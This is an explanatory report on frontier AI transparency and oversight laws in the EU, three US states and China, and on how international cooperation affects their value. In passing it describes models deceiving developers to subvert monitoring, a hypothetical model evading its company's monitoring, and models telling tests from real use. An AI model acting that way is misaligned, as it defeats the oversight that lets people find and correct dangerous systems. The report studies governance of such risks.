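# International cooperation and the effectiveness of AI transparency and oversight

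## What do AI transparency and oversight laws require, and whom do they bind?

AI transparency and oversight laws require companies that build AI to disclose information about their systems and accept outside supervision. The laws discussed here concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which drew on the guidance of more than 100 experts, defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

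Until recently, the developers of these models mostly supervised themselves. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still described most risk management as voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to require parts of it by law. California's statute took effect in January 2026, and the European Union began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models that August. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

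Transparency here means duties to disclose information about a model, its risks, its safeguards or its incidents to the public or a regulator, such as by posting a summary of safety tests. Oversight is the power of an outside body to examine, question, correct or stop what a developer or user of AI does. For example, a regulator may be able to demand a company's model, run other tests on it and order the company to withdraw it. A regime is a set of rules and the bodies that apply them.

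Every oversight regime is jurisdiction-limited, meaning that it has legal force only over the territory, market or companies its government can reach. AI models cross borders easily. A developer can train a model in one country and sell access to it in a hundred others, and once it publishes the model's parameters, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy.

### Four kinds of duty

The most common requirement is to publish a safety framework, a document in which the developer explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous and what it does if so. California's law requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects, according to the statute text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). These include the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous, the safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, the security of the model's weights (the trained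 numbers that determine its output) and the risks of using the model inside the company. But the developer chooses the thresholds, so a company with a lax framework can comply in full.

Incident reports are meant to let a regulator learn quickly what has gone wrong. The three American state laws share one narrow definition of a "critical safety incident". Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single event will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Only one kind of incident requires no actual harm, which is a model deceiving its developer in order to subvert monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must materially raise the catastrophic risk. If a foreign intelligence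 service copied a frontier model from an American company, the incident clauses would therefore require no report until someone was killed or injured as a result.

A third kind of duty is to submit to tests of the model or audits of the company. European officials can request access to a model and evaluate it. Illinois requires audits. From 2028, a large developer there must hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest, show that auditor its unredacted documents, and publish a redacted copy of the findings within 30 days. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works. That is partly true, but under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor judges whether the company has substantially complied with the section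 on frameworks, and much of that section requires the company to follow rules it wrote itself.

The strictest duty is to get approval before release, which neither the EU nor any of the three states requires for frontier models. New York and Illinois do forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but that statement lists names, addresses, owners and contact persons, so it is closer to a business registration than to a licence.

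### The main regimes in December 2026

The table sets out five regimes. The New York entries come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The China entries come from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023. An asterisk marks duties that apply only to large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue.

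| Regime | Trigger | Main duties | Dates and deadlines | Penalties | Link to the territory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Any general-purpose model; extra duties for "systemic risk", which the act presumes above 10^25 training operations | All: documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content. Systemic risk: notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026; incident reports without undue delay | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; market restriction, withdrawal or recall | Provider offers the model on the EU market, wherever its headquarters |
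| California SB 53 | Model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Framework\*, transparency report at release, incident reports, regular summaries of risks from internal use\*, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation\* | No territorial clause |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California but without whistleblower rules; disclosure statement\* | In force from 1 January 2027; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation\*; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement\* | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
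| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California; disclosure statement\*; yearly independent audit\* | Disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, framework and audit from 1 January 2028; incident deadlines as in New York | As in New York | Disclosure statement: model developed, deployed or operated at least partly in Illinois |
| China, Interim Measures | Generative AI service for the public; extra duties if it can sway public opinion | Security assessment and filing of the algorithm; action against illegal content; explanation of training data to inspectors | In force since 15 August 2023 | Warnings, correction orders, suspension of the service, penalties under other laws | Service to the public in mainland China |

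The EU has only recently begun enforcing its AI Act. The Act lets the Commission's AI Office request documents and model access, order providers to reduce risks, and fine them, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission calls technical dialogue with companies its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue falls short (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, 2026). On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A provider can be fined just for refusing to answer, The Next Web reported. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the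 EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

Companies can show that they meet the act's duties by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must comply with the content of the code's three chapters in some other way. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

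In July 2026 the EU delayed part of its AI law through an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus. The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models and the AI Office's powers over them kept their original dates (Cooley, 2026). Some of the enforcement arrangements are still being set up. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) warns that enforcement also depends on member states naming national authorities and paying for them.

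The American state laws resemble each other because New York rewrote its act to match California's, in changes Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) identifies two remaining differences: New York has a much shorter deadline for incident reports, and its regulator has broad power to write further rules. Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to the same firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The future of all three laws is uncertain. An executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the administration has asked Congress to override state rules on AI development.

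Europe and the states differ more in the size of their penalties than in the duties they impose. For a company with yearly revenue of €10 billion, the maximum European penalty is €300 million, and the Commission can also bar the model from a market of some 450 million people. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. In all three states, the main penalty clause covers only large developers. A company with revenue of $400 million that trains a frontier model has to report incidents, but that clause sets no fine for failing to do so.

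A threshold of 10^26 training operations is an easy trigger to write into a statute, but it has always been a rough proxy for danger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argued that the threshold already failed to cover some capable models. Its main example was o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, almost certainly with less training compute than the threshold. Such models gain much of their ability from reinforcement learning and from computing time spent on each answer. It is also unclear whether the count should include failed training runs or the compute used to produce artificial training data, and a company near the threshold has an incentive to choose the count that keeps it below. The paper proposes basing the duties on features of the company instead, such as its yearly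 spending on AI research.

The state laws assign the heavier duties according to a developer's revenue, and their count of operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But the framework and transparency report requirements don't cover a model below 10^26 operations, even when the largest developer releases it. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

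These laws mostly bind companies that want customers in the jurisdiction. The EU and China regulate what providers offer on their markets, and New York also covers models developed or operated in the state. California's act has no such clause, so its outer limit depends on general principles about whom a state may regulate. Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment under the state laws, because they define the term to include making a model available for copying or modification. However, a state may struggle to collect a fine from a foreign publisher with no office, assets or customers there. The laws mostly do not cover military AI.

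China comes closest to requiring approval before release. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities, and in practice the large public chatbots have done both before launch. The rules do not cover a company that develops a model for research or internal use without offering it to the Chinese public. They mainly regulate what a service tells its users, so a Chinese filing and a Californian framework address rather different concerns. China is still only planning a general AI law. In November 2026 the national economic planning agency announced that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng.

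Three proposals in the US Congress would go further than state laws, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reported that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

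### Cooperative and fragmented worlds

The effect of these laws depends partly on what other governments do. Relations between governments fall somewhere between two extremes. In a cooperative world, the main AI powers share information, align their rules and accept some checks on each other. In a fragmented world, they withhold information, let their rules diverge and treat AI as a contest.

Suppose a developer in one country discovers that its newest model, which banks and hospitals in a second country also use, has been evading the company's monitoring. Without any cooperation between the two governments, officials in the second country hear of it from the press or not at all. If the governments hold talks, their officials at least know whom to call and what the other side means by an incident. An agreement on incident notices requires the first country's regulator to pass the report on.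 With shared testing, specialists from both countries examine the model and compare results. Under mutual recognition, each government accepts the other's tests or approvals as its own, so the developer need not repeat them, but careless testing in one country then affects both.

Verified commitments are harder. Each government makes a promise, such as to block the release of any model that fails a given test, and gives the other a way to check that it keeps the promise. Under joint enforcement, the two governments act together against a violator, so a company that loses access to one market for breaking the rules cannot turn to the other.

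Governments need not move through this scale in order, and one government can be at different points with different partners. Existing law already contains parts of it. All three state acts let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, if the state has designated one. This is recognition, but only in one direction and within one country. The provisions for sharing those reports offer less support for international cooperation. California's officials may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the list does not include foreign regulators. New York's act uses the broader phrase "other governmental entities", which could perhaps include them.

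### What counts as effective

From here on, an AI law's effectiveness means how much harm it prevents, measured as the expected harm without the law minus the expected harm with it. This includes harm abroad, because moving an accident to another country doesn't prevent it. Counting published frameworks, audits or incident reports measures compliance rather than effectiveness. California's legislators acknowledged this distinction in SB 53, stating that they intended to create more transparency but that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care.

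A published document prevents harm only if it contains something true and important, somebody with the skill to understand it reads it, and that reader has the power to make the developer act, whether by fine, lawsuit, lost customers or embarrassment. The developer must then change the model or its handling in time. The prospect of disclosure may also prevent harm earlier, if a company fixes a flaw to avoid having to describe it. Even the first condition, that the document contain something true and important, can fail. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarised, The Future Society and other organisations complained that the act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to verify figures such as compute use and test results. Bengio and colleagues also reported that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so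 tests could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

Nobody can yet measure how much harm these laws have prevented. The disasters they target are rare, so a year without one is weak evidence that a law works. Incident counts can also mislead, because a rise may reflect more accidents or more honest reporting. California's emergency office is due to begin annual reports of anonymised, aggregated incident data in January 2027. Even a good series of these reports would not show how many incidents would have happened without the law.

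## Why does the same law reduce less risk when other countries do not cooperate?

A national AI law can reduce risk only from the developers it applies to, and some of those may move away. Leakage is the part of a law's benefit that is lost because the regulated activity moves or grows elsewhere. One cause is regulatory arbitrage, the usually legal practice of moving an activity to a place with weaker rules to avoid stricter ones.

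### Four reasons to act internationally

Some AI rules do not need cooperation from other countries. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) identifies four factors that give governments a reason to act together, and assesses nine policy areas against them.

One reason is that harm crosses borders. A government deciding how strict to be mostly counts the harm to its own residents, so it will tend to tolerate more danger than the world as a whole would want. A country with weak rules can also become a source of harm without intending to, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). In one slow route the paper describes, harmful outputs from one country's systems enter the data that developers elsewhere use to train their next models.

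Another reason is arbitrage. A tax on data centres encourages companies to train and run their models in another state or country, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts less of this movement if several jurisdictions adopt the tax together. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that companies can easily transfer models across borders. They may therefore not need to move their staff. The paper also raises a harder case, in which a developer abroad trains a model on Europeans' personal data, probably in breach of EU privacy law, and someone else adapts the model for a local purpose. It is unclear what a European regulator should do about the second person, who had no part in the breach.

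Governments also differ in how well they can govern AI. Testing a frontier model takes specialists, computers and access to the model, which most governments lack. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) draws on earlier research that divides the world into a "Compute North", which can govern how companies train models, and a "Compute South", which can mostly govern only how people use them. A government in the Compute South depends on tests done elsewhere. If the country that hosts the developer keeps its results secret, that government may have to make decisions about the model without any test results.

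The remaining factor is incompatible rules. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on technical standards for AI, a developer may have to repeat its assessments because regulators in one country class its system as low risk while regulators in another class it as high risk. Repeating an assessment costs money, but the effect on safety is less clear, since the second assessment sometimes catches what the first one missed. Incompatible definitions do harm safety when two regulators want to pool their incident reports but have counted different things.

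Dennis and colleagues found that international action has strong benefits in five of the nine areas: oversight of compute providers (companies that rent out computing power), content provenance (ways to trace where a text or image came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management protocols. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, bias mitigation and chip distribution. In its summary, *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, the Centre for Future Generations, one of the partner institutes, recommends handling those four nationally or with less international involvement.

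The main duties in the frontier AI laws (safety frameworks, incident reports and tests) therefore fall in the group where cooperation adds most. The result for chips is more surprising, and may reflect how few companies make advanced chips, which lets a handful of governments restrict supply without wide agreement. The ranking comes from an analysis of incentives, and nobody has measured how much harm cooperation in each area would prevent.

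### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that five developers each have a 2% chance per year of causing a disaster that harms the whole world, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is one minus the chance that all five avoid one:

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

Now suppose that a law halves the risk at the three developers it reaches. The total risk falls to 1 − (0.99³ × 0.98²), or 6.8%. If one of the three moves abroad and goes back to its old practices, the total is 7.8%, so about a third of the law's benefit is lost. If other governments adopt the same law so that it covers all five developers, the total is 4.9%.

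However, the developers outside the law may take more risks to catch up with a rival, which would raise their risk above 2%. Players who had fallen behind tended to do this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). If the risk at the two uncovered developers rises to about 3.5% each, the total returns to 9.6% and the law no longer reduces it. Once a third developer has moved abroad, a rise to about 2.7% at each of the three is enough to cancel the benefit.

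The result depends heavily on the assumption that all developers are equally dangerous. Suppose that the three covered developers each start with a 3% risk and the other two with 0.5%. The total risk without the law is still 9.6%, but the law now cuts it to 5.4%. If the covered developers start at 1% and the others at 3.5%, the law only cuts the total to 8.3%. A law that covers few companies can therefore achieve most of the reduction that covering every company would, if those few are the dangerous ones. This makes the number of countries that sign an agreement a poor guide to its value.

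The effect of the law also depends on whether the developers' risks are independent. Suppose instead that all five use the same flawed technique, and that whatever triggers a disaster at a safer developer also triggers one at every riskier developer. The yearly chance of at least one disaster is then 2%, and it stays at 2% when the law covers three developers, because the risk at the other two is unchanged. It falls to 1% only if the law covers all five.

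The result also changes if each disaster harms only the country where the developer works. Suppose the three covered developers share a home country. The law cuts that country's own risk from 5.9% to 3.0%, whatever other governments do. If one developer then leaves, the home country's risk falls further, to 2.0%. If it joins the two uncovered developers in a second country, the risk there rises from 4.0% to 5.9%. The chance of a disaster somewhere in the world is still 7.8%, so the move undoes as much of the law's global benefit as before, but the government that passed the law has no selfish reason to care.

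Cooperation therefore matters most for dangers that cross borders, such as an engineered pandemic or a spreading cyberattack, and least for problems such as biased hiring software, which mainly hurts people where employers use it.

### How governments and companies respond to each other

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) treats developers' decisions about whether to move as part of a game between governments and companies. Its model is verbal and draws on historical cases, with no numerical estimates, so it can explain why companies might move but not how many will.

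In the local version, a government first decides whether to regulate, usually starting with conduct inside its own territory, where it has police, officials and information. A company can then comply, leave the market or evade the rules by moving the activity somewhere laxer while still hoping to serve customers in the original country. If the company evades the rules, the government can tolerate this or enforce them more strongly, including by extending its law to activity abroad.

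Evasion is harder for some products than for others. Customs officers can stop a shipment of cars at a port, but a gambling website can serve customers from almost anywhere. Google Books is a closer parallel to AI. Google scanned the books in the United States, where its fair-use defence succeeded. European copyright law did not apply to copying done in America, although Europeans could use the finished service. AI developers may similarly be able to avoid EU copyright law by training their models elsewhere. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is an open question whether that law covers training outside the EU.

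Governments can close such gaps. After an American appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018. The act requires American companies to hand over data under a valid warrant or subpoena, even if the data is stored abroad.

The local game can end with no regulation, compliance, some companies complying while others evade, or companies leaving the market. Google and Meta left China rather than meet some of its requirements, and Apple and Meta have held back AI models from Europe, citing its regulatory environment.

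Although evasion is easy for digital products, Lancieri and colleagues describe it as "relatively rare", partly because companies expect governments to respond. This is some evidence that fewer developers would relocate than the ease of moving suggests. But the evidence applies mainly to companies that want to keep customers in the regulated market. A developer that never sold there, or one that publishes its model's weights for anyone to copy, has much less reason to fear a foreign regulator.

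Internationally, governments also compete with each other. A company can share its gains from evasion with a host country, which gives the host a reason to keep its rules weak. For example, Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation. It gained well-paid jobs and exports, while other EU countries bore some of the harm. Luxembourg and the Netherlands responded by offering incentives too. Governments may also write rules that favour local industry over foreign competitors.

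The cost of complying with many sets of rules has the opposite effect. If each country's rules differ, a company has to pay more lawyers and build several versions of its product. The outcome depends on how much governments disagree and how much companies gain from selling one product everywhere.

| Global outcome | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Rules differ, but adapting the product is cheap | Consumer protection in the US and Europe |
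| International harmonisation | Separate rules are costly and governments can bridge their differences | Coordination of merger reviews |
| Unilateral imposition (the "Brussels effect") | Companies apply one large market's strict rules everywhere and other governments do not strongly object | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers |
| Fragmentation (the "splinternet") | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Content rules that led Google and Meta to withdraw services from several countries |

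### Has the forecast of fragmentation held up?

Lancieri and colleagues predicted that AI regulation would fragment, with occasional bursts of cooperation, perhaps within blocs such as one joining the United States and Europe against China. They did not expect worldwide harmonisation or a Brussels effect. In a 2025 summary for ProMarket, they called this outcome "strategic fragmentation". Their main evidence was a January 2025 executive order that rescinded several Biden-era AI safety and transparency measures. They also cited a provision, then before Congress, that would have barred American states from regulating AI for ten years.

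Events since then mostly fit that account. The EU is enforcing its own act, China is planning its own general AI law, and the Trump administration has told federal agencies to challenge state laws it considers too burdensome. Lancieri and colleagues also warned that companies could use international competition to weaken regulation. The EU has delayed its rules for high-risk systems, which is consistent with that warning, but it has not delayed the duties for frontier models.

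The game fits the United States less well because it treats each country as a single player. The ten-year ban never took effect, and California, New York and Illinois have harmonised their laws closely even though the federal government opposed this. Several large American developers have also signed the EU's code of practice rather than simply abandoning Europe.

Lancieri and colleagues expected access to data to replace computing power as the main bottleneck in AI. That premise now looks weaker because developers get much of a model's ability from computing time spent on each answer, as Ansari also notes. Control over chips and data centres may therefore stay more important in the contest between governments than they expected. This doesn't undermine their broader prediction, since governments can compete over chips as easily as over data.

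The forecast of fragmentation with bursts of cooperation is also hard to prove wrong, because it covers nearly every situation between a global treaty and a complete break. Lancieri and colleagues did say that a growing international consensus that AI threatens humanity and justifies safeguards like those on nuclear weapons could change their minds. They saw no such consensus in 2025. By September 2026, more than 1,300 computer scientists had publicly asked Washington to back international work on tools for controlling the pace of frontier AI, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). This suggests that expert opinion is moving, but it is still far from agreement among governments.

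### Which oversight tools does cooperation improve?

*Beyond Training* compares twenty oversight mechanisms under different kinds of authority. All of them apply to inference, when a trained model answers requests. Six monitor what a system does, seven verify claims about it and seven enforce limits on it. Ansari rated each one as a lever (a central tool), supporting, irrelevant or blocked by the scenario itself.

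In the domestic scenario, a single government has legal authority only within its territory, and Ansari counts seven levers and nine supporting mechanisms. In the multilateral scenario, two or more governments coordinate through shared rules, mutual recognition or joint enforcement, and Ansari counts five levers and eleven supporting mechanisms. Each scenario has four irrelevant mechanisms and no blocked ones.

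Of the 20 mechanisms compared, six rate higher in the multilateral scenario, eight rate lower and six rate the same. Those that rate lower include licences for each deployment, filters on a model's output, limits on how many requests a customer can send, and off-switches. A national regulator can order a company to adopt these, but an international agreement can only harmonise those orders.

Most of the mechanisms that become more effective when countries cooperate are forms of verification. One is attestation, in which secure hardware produces a signed statement of what software it is running. Others are signed records of an AI agent's actions and reports on a model's capabilities. This evidence is of little use to foreign officials unless they trust whoever vouches for it, and governments can build that trust by setting up a shared authority. Cooperation also helps governments monitor computation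 spread across several countries, because each government sees only part of it.

This suggests a division of labour in which national authorities give the orders and cooperation helps them check what happens beyond their borders. Without cooperation, a determined company can avoid even a strong domestic law by moving its inference abroad. A single request may come from one country and go to a provider based in a second, which runs the model in a data centre in a third.

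These ratings are one researcher's judgement. Ansari used documentation from Amazon's Bedrock service, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to assess how ready the mechanisms were. A second person re-rated the readiness of seven mechanisms and agreed exactly on five, but nobody re-rated the scenarios. The table of ratings also lists two unfinished verification methods as supporting under multilateral cooperation, while the paper's text calls them irrelevant or blocked in every scenario. If the text is right, only four mechanisms gain from cooperation.

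The counts also treat every mechanism as equally important, although one might prevent far more harm than the rest. In a separate analysis, Ansari found that none of the twenty mechanisms was adequate against a state that runs models on its own infrastructure, and only three offered even partial protection. So these tools are weakest against a capable government that refuses to cooperate, which is the most worrying actor when countries do not work together.

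### What cooperation costs

The worked example leaves out the possible drawbacks of extending the law to all five developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that international coordination can mean long negotiations, limits on national sovereignty, less experimentation and less freedom to adapt rules to local conditions.

Slow bargaining could increase risk if governments wait for an agreement before passing national laws. Using the invented numbers, suppose they wait two years for an agreement that covers all five developers. The risk in each of those years is 9.6% instead of the 6.8% it would be under national laws alone. Once the agreement takes effect, the yearly risk is 4.9% instead of 6.8%, so it takes about three years of full coverage to make up for the delay. This is a good reason to pass national laws first and negotiate afterwards, provided that the early laws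 do not make a later agreement harder.

Common AI standards can conflict with national sovereignty in practical ways. *The Early Death of International AI Governance* argues that harmonised standards currently require giving outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, or at least to the institutions that oversee them. Leicht thinks that making such rules verifiable is politically untenable for both the United States and China. Common standards can also favour large companies, since small firms and poorer countries may lack the staff to meet them.

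Another danger is that everyone makes the same mistake. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history of other international regimes to identify disadvantages as well as advantages in centralising AI governance. Suppose that any set of safety tests has a 20% chance of being worthless. If all five developers use one common set, the average yearly risk is 5.8%. If each uses a different set and the sets fail independently, the average is practically the same, at 5.9%.

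With a common set of tests, there is a 20% chance that the tests protect nobody. With five separate sets, the chance that all of them fail is about 0.03%. This difference matters if the world could recover from one disaster but not from several at once. Separate rules also make a failure easier to notice, because regulators can compare their results with those of a country that tests differently.

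## Can one jurisdiction's rules change how AI is developed abroad?

A government can sometimes influence foreign AI developers without help from their home governments. It can set conditions for selling in its market, pass a law that others choose to copy, or restrict the supply of something developers need, such as advanced chips.

### Market access and the Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 to describe how EU rules spread through markets without a treaty. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes the de facto effect, in which companies change the products they sell outside the EU, from the de jure effect, in which EU rules influence other governments' laws. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, had both effects. The paper predicted that parts of the EU's AI rules would probably have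 both too, and that American and Chinese rules would probably have less influence abroad.

A de facto effect depends on four conditions. The market must be valuable enough that companies would rather comply than leave. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, since otherwise complying changes nothing abroad. The regulator must be able to catch and punish violations. And selling a separate version in the regulated market must cost more than following the rules everywhere.

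A hypothetical example shows how these conditions interact. A company earns €800 million a year from a model in Europe, and a new EU rule requires it to remove dangerous biological data before training. Removing the data makes the model slightly less useful, which reduces the company's worldwide sales by €50 million. Training a second model just for Europe would cost €500 million, so the company trains one safer model and sells it everywhere. If it earned only €30 million in Europe, it would leave that market instead. If the rule instead required a filter on the model's answers, the company could switch the filter on only for European users for €1 million, and users elsewhere would see no change.

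The EU market is large enough that most developers release their models there, though sometimes late. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the British research centre GovAI, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. Delays have generally become rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market.

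The EU's rules for frontier models may not be strict enough to change much abroad. Many of the duties resemble what leading developers already did voluntarily. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI publicly explained in July 2026 how its safety, security and transparency work matched the EU's code of practice. Such an explanation could describe either new precautions or existing ones presented in the code's terms, and only new precautions would be a Brussels effect.

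Regulatory capacity is probably the weakest of the four conditions. The London think tank Chatham House puts the EU's budget for implementing and enforcing the AI Act at €1 billion, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion in 2026 alone. Testing a model costs far less than building one, so regulators don't need to spend as much. But Chatham House argues that regulators cannot hire enough specialists to match the companies' expertise.

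Whether a company can cheaply split its product between markets depends on which part of the product a rule covers. Training is expensive, and its results are the same wherever the model runs, so rules about training should have the most influence abroad. Filters, age checks and labels are easy to vary by country. However, a company can also split its product cheaply by launching later in the stricter market. In 2024, Anthropic released the web version of Claude 3 Opus in the EU 71 days later than in the United States, at a time when it was the highest-ranked model. Software developers in the EU could use the model through Anthropic's programming interface from the first day.

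GovAI's findings on causes also complicate the theory. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. The main barrier was data protection law, especially its application to training on personal data. Under the theory, companies should tend to follow a rule about training everywhere, because following it in only one region is expensive. In many of these cases, however, they postponed or cancelled the European launch and released the model elsewhere as planned.

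GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act itself had caused delays. This finding is weak evidence about the act's future effects, because its duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

### Who signed the Code of Practice?

Companies' responses to the code of practice give some evidence of how willing they are to accept European rules. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest as "overreach", according to TechInformed.

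Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). No Chinese developer is on the Commission's list of signatories. The act still binds Meta and any Chinese company that offers a model in the EU.

Most leading American developers signed the code rather than leave Europe or prove compliance another way, but this doesn't show that they train or test models differently as a result. A better test would be to compare a company's safety practices before and after it signed, including for models it has not released in Europe, but nobody has published such a comparison.

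Chatham House judges that the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI". It argues that Europe has few frontier AI companies and makes few chips, so critics accuse its officials of regulating an industry in which Europe has little at stake. Many governments that might have copied the EU have moved away from binding rules, turned to other regional bodies or sought deals with the United States or China. Chatham House also calls the EU's code of practice contested, non-binding and vulnerable to political pressure.

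This argument is stronger against the de jure effect than against the de facto one. Chatham House acknowledges that most major AI companies have agreed to follow the code, and companies can comply with a law worldwide even if other governments are reluctant to copy it. The 2022 prediction therefore looks too optimistic about legislation, but it is too early to judge the part about products.

The American state laws resemble the European rules in requiring risk management and incident reports, but the similarity may come mostly from AI companies' existing practices rather than from European influence. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state proposals failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

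### Influence by example and the London effect

A country with a smaller market can still write a law that foreign governments or companies find useful. While the British government was preparing a bill on frontier AI, *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, December 2024) proposed that the bill aim for a "London effect". The paper argued that few countries had regulated frontier AI, so a clear and well-designed British law could set the pattern for others. Such a law could influence foreign companies without raising many difficult questions about British authority abroad.

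Caputo and colleagues also proposed a law that would give the UK some direct power over foreign developers. It would cover companies, wherever they are based, whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the UK. British officials would normally rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators but could act themselves in an emergency. Developers that publish their models' weights would get free evaluations and safety certificates as an incentive to take part.

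The proposal depends heavily on British expertise, because Britain has little economic power over AI developers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) notes that the UK lacks both the EU's power to shape markets and the United States' direct influence over the AI industry. The UK does have the AI Security Institute, a government body with over a hundred technical experts that tests frontier models before release, with the developers' voluntary cooperation. Other governments could copy the institute's methods even if Britain never passed an AI law.

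The UK does not yet have a frontier AI law that other countries could copy. The Labour government elected in 2024 had promised one, but by October 2026 it still could not agree how far the rules should go, according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. That month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) to "legislate wherever necessary" but added that no single country could deal with these challenges alone. In November, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee confirmed in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI. It identified ten gaps, including the lack of any legal power to access a model, require incident reports or halt a deployment.

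On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He feared that Britain would lose access to the most advanced models, and he also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that officials worried the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP and committee chair, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

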